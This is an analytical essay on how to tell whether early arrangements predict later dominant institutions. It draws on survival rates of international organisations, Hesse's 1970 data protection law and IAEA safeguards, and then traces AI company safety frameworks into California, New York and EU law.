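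Some scholars of international relations suspect that states join only the organisations whose rules they would have followed anyway, an argument that Gray (2018) reviews in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*. If they are right, a long list of members is weak evidence that the rules change what states do. Adoption of an early arrangement is stronger evidence when the adopters gave something up, for example by letting in an inspector they could not dismiss or by losing a sale. It also helps to know what they received in return, since a government may accept a burdensome rule to secure a trade deal and drop it once the deal is safe.

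An early instance tells us more if it has survived pressure, such as a change of government. Jamaica's withdrawal from the West Indian Federation in 1961, soon followed by that of Trinidad and Tobago, ended the federation by 1962. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that the withdrawal of a region's most powerful state is associated with survival. Many of these powerful states later return, often after reforms. One possible explanation is that powerful states leave in order to bargain, and that they bargain only over organisations that matter. If an arrangement has never faced a hostile government or a decision that required sacrifices, we don't yet know whether it would survive one.

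The four answers tend to go together, because a body with money and legal powers is likely to do well on all of them. Passing all four tests is therefore weaker evidence than four independent signs would be, and multiplying four likelihood ratios of 10 would repeat the mistake of counting copied laws separately.

### How often institutions survive

The tests help estimate the likelihood ratio, but not the prior. The natural starting point for the prior is a base rate, which is how often things of a given kind turn out a given way. There is no base rate for early AI arrangements becoming dominant, and some people doubt that any record from before AI applies to AI. The closest large body of evidence is about whether international organisations survive, which is usually much easier than becoming dominant.

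Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, so it excludes loose forums and dialogues. Those that ceased to exist lasted 23 years on average. Only 47 of the 561, about 8%, ended within ten years of their founding, so surviving for five or six years is weak evidence that a body will last.

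Gray's 2026 paper states that international organisations "very rarely die outright", which looks hard to reconcile with 39%. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a death. The 218 organisations counted as dead include 61 that gave way to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations, and 40 that merged with another body or became part of one. Excluding these, about a fifth of all the organisations disappeared. Someone looking for precursors may well prefer the lower figure, since a body that hands its functions to a successor is often what they hope to find.

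An organisation can also survive while doing very little. Gray's 2018 paper classifies international economic organisations since 1950 by what they do. To count as alive, an organisation had to meet at least once a year and make some progress towards its stated goals. About 52% did, around 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, with offices and occasional activity but little progress. A researcher who checked only whether these organisations still existed would find that about nine in ten did, but miss that roughly four in ten of the survivors were achieving very little.

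Zombie organisations sometimes recover, however. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement between North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray points out in the later paper that a dormant organisation can preserve legal authority and working contacts at low cost until governments want them again.

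These rates also depend on the period and on the organisation's type and size. About 5% of existing organisations died in the 1980s, compared with 18% in the 1990s and 29% in the 1940s. Technical and scientific bodies have survived relatively well, while security organisations have been the most likely to disappear without a replacement. An international body that tests AI models could reasonably be classed as either. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones. Precursors are mostly small, so the survival rate of major organisations is a poor guide to theirs.

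There is less evidence on how often early signs of change lead to anything than on how often organisations do. In 2009, a group of conservation researchers used horizon scanning to pick 15 little-known issues that might affect biodiversity around the world. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, checked how these issues had since developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

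Eleven of the 15 issues went on to matter, but this doesn't mean that an early AI arrangement has a 73% chance of growing. The scan listed issues, and an issue can become important while every institution that tries to deal with it fails. People who wrote the original scan also took part in the review, so they were partly judging their own work. Above all, the review has no comparison group, so it gives some idea of what happened after a sign appeared but none of what happened without one. If researchers had drawn 15 other little-known issues at random in 2009 and ten of those had also gone on to matter, the scanners' choices would have added very little.

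### The failures that drop out of sight

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others are harder to see. A historian who works backwards from a successful institution will nearly always find a small early version of it, since large institutions rarely appear fully formed. This suggests that P(S | D) is high, but it doesn't help estimate P(S | not D), which depends on the small early versions that led nowhere, and few histories are written about those.

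Research on international organisations long focused on those that survived. Scholars wrote a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War, for example, but seldom compared it with alliances that dissolved once the threat had passed. A feature of NATO cannot explain its survival if those alliances had it too.

Standard datasets can also hide failures. Gray's 2018 paper gives the example of the Organization of Central American States, which folded after 1973. A successor appeared only in 1993, yet a well-known study of democracy recorded the organisation as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992. Anyone who used that record to estimate how long regional bodies last would have overstated this one's lifespan by about two decades.

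As with leading jurisdictions, the remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. A researcher studying outside inspection of companies, for example, could list every inspection scheme that began in a given industry over a given decade, then find out what became of each. This is slow, and records of failed schemes are usually poor, but even a rough count of failures would be better than none, because P(S | not D) made such a difference in the invented example.

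### When governments act alike without copying

Even a list that includes the failures does not show whether governments influenced each other or arrived at similar arrangements independently, which is called spurious diffusion. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) gives the spread of American legal style to other countries as an example of spurious diffusion. Other researchers had attributed that spread to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation within each country, not to imitation of the United States.

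Braun and Gilardi's model shows how the two processes can produce the same pattern. A government compares its existing policy with an alternative. The existing policy has a payoff U₁, which combines votes with how much the government likes the policy itself, and an effectiveness m between 0 and 1. The alternative has payoff U₂ and effectiveness n. Changing policy costs C, and an attempt at reform succeeds with probability p. The government tries to change if:

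n × U₂ − m × U₁ > C / p

In another invented example, both payoffs are 1, m is 0.5, n is 0.6, C is 0.1 and p is 0.5. The left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.2, so the government keeps its existing policy. If an accident then exposes the same weakness in many countries' rules and m falls to 0.2 in all of them, the left side rises to 0.4 and they all change policy without paying attention to each other.

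Alternatively, one country adopts the new policy for its own reasons, without an accident, and it works well. Other governments raise their estimate of n from 0.6 to 0.8, the left side becomes 0.3, and they adopt the policy too. Braun and Gilardi call this learning. They also describe other ways one government can influence another, including economic competition, pressure from powerful states, and the habit of treating a widespread policy as the obvious choice.

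A list of adoption dates might look the same whether governments are learning from an early law or all reacting to the same accident. If they are learning from it, repealing the law, or showing that it failed, could stop others from following. If they are all reacting to an accident, the early law is still some evidence about what the others will do, because it indicates that conditions have changed, but repealing it would not stop them from passing similar laws.

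Social security gives researchers a chance to separate the two explanations. Collier and Messick studied when 59 countries adopted their first programme, beginning with Germany's sickness insurance in 1883. Later adopters were far less developed when they adopted than earlier ones had been, which suggests that industrial development at home isn't the whole explanation. This pattern fits imitation, but Collier and Messick also attribute it partly to the larger role of the state in countries that developed later. They doubt that anyone can definitively settle the relative importance of the two explanations.

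For an AI law, the most useful evidence would come from places where only one explanation for adopting it applies. A government with no frontier developers and no recent accident that adopts the law is probably copying it. If a government designs a similar law before it could have seen the original, it is probably responding to the same problem, and its law is much closer to a second, independent piece of evidence.

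### Early choices and critical junctures

An early arrangement can also help bring about the result it seems to predict. Path dependence means earlier steps make some later choices easier and others harder. Setting up an institution takes long negotiations, so governments are often willing to keep a mediocre one. Officials and companies learn its rules, and each new member makes it more useful to the rest. After some years, a better design may not be worth switching to.

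A standard mathematical illustration uses an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. At the start, red and blue are equally likely to end up in the majority. If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority rises to 75%, and if the second is also red, it rises to 87.5%. Once the urn holds hundreds of balls, a single draw hardly changes the odds. In a process like this, an early instance is strong evidence because it influences everything that follows. Real institutions follow this pattern less closely, because governments can scrap existing arrangements and start again.

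They are most likely to do so at a critical juncture, a fairly short period when the usual constraints loosen and decisions have lasting effects. Wars are the clearest examples. Many international organisations collapsed in the 1930s and 1940s, and the number founded rose sharply after both world wars. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, likewise finds that external shocks are a leading reason such organisations end. A crisis can therefore destroy a promising precursor shortly before governments become willing to build the arrangement it foreshadowed.

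The OECD's history shows both a juncture and path dependence. In 1948, the United States needed a body to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a United Nations commission for Europe already existed, but American officials chose not to use them and created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. When Marshall funds wound down in the 1950s, the organisation lost its main purpose and produced less, but its members kept meeting. In 1961, they turned it into the OECD and gave it new work on economic policy, statistics and development aid.

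In 1947, a researcher looking for the precursor of an economic club of rich countries would probably have chosen one of the three existing bodies. In 1957, the right choice would have been an organisation that seemed to be running out of things to do. Its record of output would have been a poor guide to its future, and the fact that it kept meeting would have been a better one. But this is a single case, chosen because it turned out well, and many other bodies have kept meeting while achieving little.

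Critical junctures are also easier to identify afterwards. People remember the crises that led to new institutions and forget those that didn't, so the idea is itself open to survivorship bias. A researcher who expects an AI accident to create an opening for new rules should say beforehand what kind of accident would count and how soon the rules would have to follow.

### Precursors that block

An early arrangement can also make a stronger one less likely by filling the role the stronger one would have had. When Caribbean states and their neighbours founded the Association of Caribbean States in 1994, they hoped to integrate the economies of the whole region. But other organisations already performed many of the functions they had in mind, and the large and varied membership made agreement harder. The association gave up on economic integration and turned to tourism, transport and disaster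 management.

A weak arrangement can block a stronger one. It may convince the public that somebody is dealing with the problem, so legislators turn to other subjects. Companies that have paid to comply with it gain a reason to oppose anything different, and the staff who run it may defend their jobs. The blocking may also be deliberate, as when an industry offers a voluntary code to head off a law, or a national law with modest requirements overrides stricter local ones.

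Where blocking is common, the likelihood ratio falls below 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a voluntary scheme appears in 30% of the futures where binding licences become dominant and in 60% of those where they do not. Seeing the scheme should then lower a prior of 10% to about 5%, even though it performs part of the same function and a historian could later describe it as a first step. The same scheme might also be good evidence for lasting self-regulation, so a claim that something is a strong precursor needs to specify what it is a precursor of.

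Europe's mutual aid societies suggest one way a weak arrangement can lead to a stronger one. As the societies grew, mismanagement and fraud bankrupted many, and contributors lost their money. Governments responded with regulation, which usually included audits, and later made membership compulsory in some dangerous trades. The societies had shown that workers wanted insurance but that private funds could not always provide it. If they had been slightly better run, governments might have left them alone for longer. A voluntary scheme that fails publicly and expensively may therefore be a better sign of binding rules to come than one that works just well enough to avoid complaints.

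## Two completed histories: data protection and atomic energy

Testing the method fairly on a completed history means choosing a cutoff date and ignoring everything that happened later. For data protection, the cutoff is March 1972, when the German state of Hesse had the world's only comprehensive law on the subject. For atomic energy, the cutoff is the end of 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a few months old. Both fields are analogies for AI, not sources of precursors, even though some people want an agency like the IAEA for AI.

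### What an observer could see in Hesse

In the 1960s, Hesse's government wanted to automate as much of its administration as possible, and a 1969 law authorised a shared computer system for state and local data. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) describes two worries that followed. Officials with computers might know far more than the elected parliament, and citizens might lose their privacy.

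The state parliament responded to both worries in the Data Protection Act of 7 October 1970. The act covered only public authorities, because the state feared that rules for companies would clash with federal law or that companies would move across the border to avoid them. It applied to all data that these authorities processed by machine, whether or not the data concerned a person. Citizens could have false entries corrected, and parliament and local councils could demand information from the computer centres.

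The act also created a data protection commissioner, whom parliament elected on the government's proposal. Nobody could give the commissioner instructions, and anyone who felt wronged could complain to him. He also had to monitor whether computers were shifting power from parliament to the government. Every authority had to answer his questions, but he could not order an authority to do anything.

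The first commissioner, according to the City of Wiesbaden, was Willi Birkelbach. His first annual report, Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter's *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), includes the kind of survey that a horizon scanner would have wanted. Birkelbach went through the laws and bills of other German states and several foreign countries and found five competing designs for a supervisor:

- a federal minister, in a bill before the German parliament
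- a committee of legislators with officials or judges, in most of the bills in other German states
- an independent agency with several members, modelled on American federal commissions
- a special court, in a French bill
- a single independent commissioner, in Hesse

Only Hesse had put its design into practice. Birkelbach also found that nearly every bill included a public register of databases, which nobody had yet set up, and a right for people to see their own data.

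An observer in 1972 could have inferred that more governments would soon legislate and that many would want a supervisor outside the ministries. The second inference was less certain, because the federal interior ministry's draft reportedly rejected any new supervisory body. Anyone who counted bills would have expected committees to become the usual form of supervision. Birkelbach also correctly observed that lawmakers elsewhere were losing interest in the balance of power and concentrating on individual privacy, which he thought was a mistake.

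The dates in his survey also help to separate copying from spurious diffusion. Legislators in Britain and the Canadian province of Ontario introduced bills with the same content in 1969, before Hesse acted. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the Christian Democrats introduced theirs the day Hesse's act became law. Several governments were evidently reacting to computers independently. But Baden-Württemberg copied its security rules from Hesse's law on computer centres.

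### From Hesse to the GDPR

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in May 1973, and Rhineland-Palatinate followed Hesse in 1974 (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Gratulation nach Hessen*, 2020). Germany's federal act came into force in January 1978. The country also gained a federal commissioner that year, despite the ministry's earlier opposition, according to the Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends.

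The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened Convention 108 for signature in 1981. The convention set common principles for computerised personal data in the public and private sectors. The EU adopted a directive in 1995, which member states had to write into their own laws. It later replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly since May 2018.

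The most durable part of the Hesse model was the supervisor's independence, although it spread unevenly. Convention 108 did not originally require an independent supervisor, and the Council of Europe added that duty only in a 2001 protocol. Anyone judging by the 1981 text alone would have dismissed the main feature of Hesse's law. The 1995 directive required every member state to have a completely independent supervisory authority, and the GDPR kept the requirement. In Hesse itself, parliament still elects the commissioner on the government's proposal, according to the unofficial translation in DATUREX's *§ 9 HDSIG*. The rights to complain and to have false data corrected also became part of European law.

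Other features disappeared or changed:

| Hesse's act of 1970 | The GDPR |
|---|---|
| Public authorities only | Public bodies and companies |
| All data processed by machine | Personal data only, including organised paper files |
| Commissioner could advise and report | Authorities can ban processing and impose fines |
| Commissioner watched the balance of power between parliament and government | No equivalent duty |

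Birkelbach had argued against two of these changes. He wanted supervision to cover data that did not concern individuals, and he thought including paper files would create too many exceptions. Critics had already told him that a commissioner without powers would be ineffective. He replied that the ministries had so far taken his suggestions seriously. That was true, but the record covered less than ten months.

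The models that relied on a minister, a special court or a committee with serving officials did not prevail. Not every country chose a single commissioner either; France, for example, set up a commission in 1978. Sweden's act created a stronger alternative, a new Data Inspection Board whose permission most people or organisations needed before keeping a computerised register of individuals. Prior permission suited a country with a few large computers, but as computers spread, Sweden confined permits to more sensitive registers, and it abandoned the system when it implemented the EU directive.

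The public register of databases lasted longer. Birkelbach called it a core demand in 1972, and the 1995 directive made most organisations notify the authorities, who kept a register. The GDPR abolished the general duty to notify and made organisations keep their own records instead. A historian would have counted the register as a success in 2000 but not in 2020.

Birkelbach's survey also noted that in November 1970 Lower Saxony's interior minister had ordered each state computer centre to appoint its own data protection officer. He dismissed this as a security job that was not comparable to his own. The GDPR now requires many organisations to appoint an internal data protection officer, alongside the independent authorities. Lower Saxony was already trying out this function, though it may not have inspired the later rule.

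It is hard to say how much of the GDPR is due to Hesse. Von Danwitz (2022), a judge at the EU's Court of Justice, credited the state with authorship and a pioneering role in the field, but he was speaking at an anniversary celebration at the invitation of Hesse's commissioner, so his praise is weak evidence of influence. The British and Canadian bills of 1969 suggest that Europe would probably have had data protection laws without Hesse. Hesse's more distinctive contribution was a working example of an independent supervisor when others had only drafts.

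### The prominent plans for atomic energy

In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic scientific knowledge about atomic energy once acceptable safeguards existed (Fischer, 2007). Safeguards are checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, mainly through inspections and accounting for the material. The three leaders wanted the United Nations to work out the details.

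The American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power project. The committee concluded that inspectors could not provide enough security as long as national governments ran their own nuclear programmes, which Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* singles out as one of its most radical conclusions. The committee's report of March 1946 therefore proposed an international authority that would own or control every activity capable of producing material for bombs, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities.

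Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946. He also proposed that the authority be able to punish violators and that no great power have a veto over its decisions. The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. A UN commission held some 200 sessions and ended its work in 1949 without agreement.

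In June 1947, the Soviet Union had also proposed that countries report on their national nuclear programmes and accept inspections. Fischer thinks this resembled the system countries accepted two decades later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies considered it inadequate. The Soviet proposal was closer to the eventual outcome than Baruch's, but neither was a precursor because neither had any inspectors at work.

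Some controls were already in place, however. In 1946, Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada also set up a joint agency that for several years bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. An observer in 1948 might reasonably have expected a few countries to govern atomic energy by controlling its raw material. That expectation became much less reasonable after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952. Canada later held talks to sell uranium to France, but they failed because Canada insisted on safeguards. In 1963, South Africa agreed to sell France uranium without safeguards, at a third of the price Canada had quoted.

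### How inspection clauses became a treaty duty

By 1953, American companies feared losing nuclear markets to British and Canadian competitors. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful atomic energy that December, and the following year Congress allowed more cooperation with other countries. The United States then signed bilateral agreements to supply reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for weapons and accepted American inspections.

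The new agency was meant to take on this work but could not. In 1957, as Fischer puts it elsewhere, the IAEA "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Countries traded nuclear material under American bilateral safeguards or under none.

Even insiders found the outcome hard to foresee. Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding statute, recalled the final conference of October 1956 in IAEA Bulletin (1997). At American prompting, the Thai delegation proposed a clause that would let a country invite the agency to inspect the country's own plants. Fischer and most of his colleagues thought this naive because they could not imagine a sane government asking for inspections. The IAEA later used that clause to inspect the many countries that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

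The IAEA soon faced a strong rival. Six Western European countries were setting up their own safeguards through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), and in 1958 the United States agreed to rely on these for the nuclear material it supplied to them. The American representative on the IAEA's board warned that the deal could destroy the agency. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also left the Soviet Union no way to check West Germany's nuclear industry, and so little reason to support the IAEA's inspections.

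Evidence in the agency's favour began to appear the same year. In June 1958, its board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division. In September, Japan asked for IAEA safeguards on the projects under its agreement with the United States, and the Americans agreed to this once the agency was ready. In January 1959, the board approved safeguards for a Japanese research reactor that used Canadian uranium. Fischer reports that Canada and Japan arranged this partly to break the deadlock on the board.

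The IAEA's first general safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts. The host country had to approve each inspector, usually received at least a week's notice and could choose the inspector's route. The rules were weak, but they gave suppliers a common standard. That year, the United States, Canada and Japan proposed consultations on replacing bilateral safeguards with the IAEA's. American officials then debated how hard to push other countries to do the same, and mostly settled on persuasion. They saw the agency's inspections as a stopgap until the great powers agreed to disarm.

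The Soviet Union reversed its position in 1963, while it was seeking common ground with the United States on arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. That year the IAEA extended its rules to reactors of every size, and over the next five years it extended them to plants that make or reprocess fuel. The UN approved the NPT in 1968. FDD's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) explains that Article III of the treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspections, once a condition of buying American fuel, became a treaty duty covering a country's entire civilian nuclear programme.

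The 1971 system restricted inspectors in some respects, making routine inspections less frequent and limiting them to agreed points inside a plant. In practice, inspectors looked only at material that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities until 1991, and the discovery of that programme led to broader rules in 1997. Acheson and Lilienthal's doubts about inspection were therefore partly right, although governments never accepted their alternative.

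### The four tests at an early date

An observer could have applied the four tests at the time and filled in the following table.

| Test | Hesse's commissioner, March 1972 | American bilateral safeguards, end of 1957 | IAEA safeguards, end of 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs its function | Partly: he had begun to review the state's computing | Yes, for American supplies | No |
| Binds people | Authorities had to answer him but could ignore his advice | Yes, if they wanted American supplies | Nobody yet |
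| Costs its adopters something | Little: the budget provided one official and one typist | Recipients accepted foreign checks, but gained reactors and fuel | Very little so far |
| Has survived pressure | Untested | Barely tested | Untested |

Hesse's commissioner scores poorly on the tests, and an observer who relied on them would have underestimated him. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would have scored better because it bound private credit agencies, which had to tell people what information they held, investigate disputed entries and pay damages for culpable violations. But over the next half-century, the United States did not extend it into a general data protection law. Binding force raises a score on these tests, whereas Hesse's contribution was a model of supervision that other governments could adopt and then strengthen.

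For atomic energy, the tests are better at identifying the function than the organisation. They correctly favour inspection, which was already under way, over international ownership, which nobody had tried. But an observer using them in 1957 would have expected American officials to keep inspecting, and a year later might have favoured Euratom, with the IAEA in last place. A better forecast would have combined two incomplete precursors, the bilateral agreements, which provided the inspections, and the IAEA, which had the membership and legal authority to take them over. The first clear sign that this might happen came in September 1958, when Japan, which already had American safeguards, asked for international ones.

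The prominent proposal can therefore differ from the eventual precursor. In 1946, diplomats argued about the Baruch Plan, but the arrangement that later spread began as a condition in supply agreements. In 1972, committees were the most commonly proposed design, but the independent commissioner was already at work. This is a reason to read contracts and minor administrative rules as well as famous plans, although a famous plan may still succeed and an obscure clause may never grow.

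Two histories cannot provide a success rate either, because both were chosen for leading to well-known arrangements. This survivorship bias would produce a rate of 100% whatever the true figure is. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a full list of the arrangements operating in 1957 and 1972, including those that failed. Even the few named here turned out very differently. The joint uranium purchases stopped working as a control, Euratom remained a regional system, and Sweden gave up its permits after about 25 years.

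## Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

AI safety frameworks went from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to a California statute two years later, while data protection took 48 years to get from Hesse's act to the GDPR. The texts in between are public, so a researcher can check what each new version kept, added and dropped.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

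For about three months, Anthropic was the only AI company with a published safety framework. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three documents differ in detail, but each sets levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at helping to make biological weapons, at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

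On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that a group of companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly counted 16 signatories, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* summarises the text as three outcomes that companies should achieve: managing risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it to outsiders. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below limits it had set itself.

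This was the largest number of signatories the promise to stop ever had, but nobody could enforce it, and there was already some reason to doubt that they would keep it. Computer Weekly noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to let outsiders test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access.

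The deadline for publishing frameworks worked better. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. This is fairly weak evidence that the companies would have kept their promise to hold back a product, which is much harder than publishing a document.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and test whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required them to be able to shut the model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

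Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which still selects models by the computation used to train them, so his stated objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The duties changed more than the way models were selected, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

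Four parts of SB 1047 returned in SB 53:

- a published safety document
- reports of serious incidents to the state
- protection for whistleblowers
- plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty to test models before release, its shutdown requirement, and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also omits a rule that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 itself to lobbying by the technology industry and finds that legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability.

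SB 53 also drew on sources other than company frameworks. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of their report. The California Legislature's analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so some of the continuity between the two bills comes from the people who worked on both.

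### New York borrows California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted its law. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law firm O'Melveny observed that California's law took an approach similar to New York's bill, which was then still awaiting the governor's signature.

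California's law then influenced New York's in turn. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the bill's text with California's. They also removed the ban on deployment and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties by defining it by revenue. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

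New York kept some provisions of its own. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly therefore has longer to report. The law also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets members of the public report incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

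New York's law reuses much of California's text, so the two laws are not fully separate signs of a growing consensus. New York's decision to enact it is still some evidence, because it involved political risk. Hochul signed the act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, as National Law Review points out. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its provisions have no track record yet.

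### Europe's code of practice

The European Union started from legislation, the AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Stricter rules apply to models that could cause very large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of these higher-risk models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

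The EU AI Act gives little detail on how developers should carry out their duties. Independent experts filled in much of it in a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter calls for developers to write a framework with risk levels, tests and matching safeguards, much like the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

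Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. European law thus accepts company practice as one way to meet a legal duty, whereas California law requires companies to have a safety framework.

| Text | What developers must publish | What they must test | Whom they must tell of incidents | Penalty |
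|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework | Severe risks, by methods they choose | No specific duty | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | A safety protocol, with redactions | Whether the model could cause or enable critical harm | Attorney general, within 72 hours | For violations that cause harm, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for repeats |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | A summary of training content | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
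| SB 53 (2025) | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Whatever their own framework promises | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Whatever their own framework promises | The new state office, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeats |

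For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, for each violation of California's SB 53. A company of that size would probably worry more about bad publicity in California than about the fine.

### Which clauses came from companies

Most of what SB 53 requires in a framework was already in the companies' documents. A large developer must explain how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, who inside the company is responsible, and when it revises the document. The required report on each new model resembles the "system cards" that developers were already publishing with their releases. SB 53 lists subjects and leaves the wording to developers, so software that looks for shared passages would probably miss what the law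 borrowed from company practice.

Legislators added most of the parts that involve somebody outside the company. These include deadlines for reporting incidents, civil penalties, a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and whistleblower protections. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, according to O'Melveny. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue annual anonymised reports on the incidents it hears of, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Some of these clauses probably have precedents in older cybersecurity and employment laws.

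SB 53 also blocks Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This may save companies from following dozens of different local rules, but it also prevents cities and counties from trying stricter ones.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's 2023 policy, the Seoul commitments, SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act all described a point at which a developer would have to hold back a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act neither describe such a point nor require a developer's framework to include one. Both laws do require developers to follow their own frameworks, so a promise to hold back a model would have some legal force if a framework contained it.

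Anthropic removed much of this promise from its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

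The company's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the latest models. Critics replied that the pledge mattered most in a close race, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, even without a pledge. They also worried that if a company rewrites its limits as it approaches them, outsiders have little reason to rely on the new ones.

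Both arguments have some force. A pause by one company out of several might achieve little, but that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Judged by the tests for a precursor, the original policy bound the company only while following it required little sacrifice. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, since it lets developers revise their frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic did announce pauses in some of their work in the summer of 2026, but these were voluntary.

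### What regulators have done with the new powers

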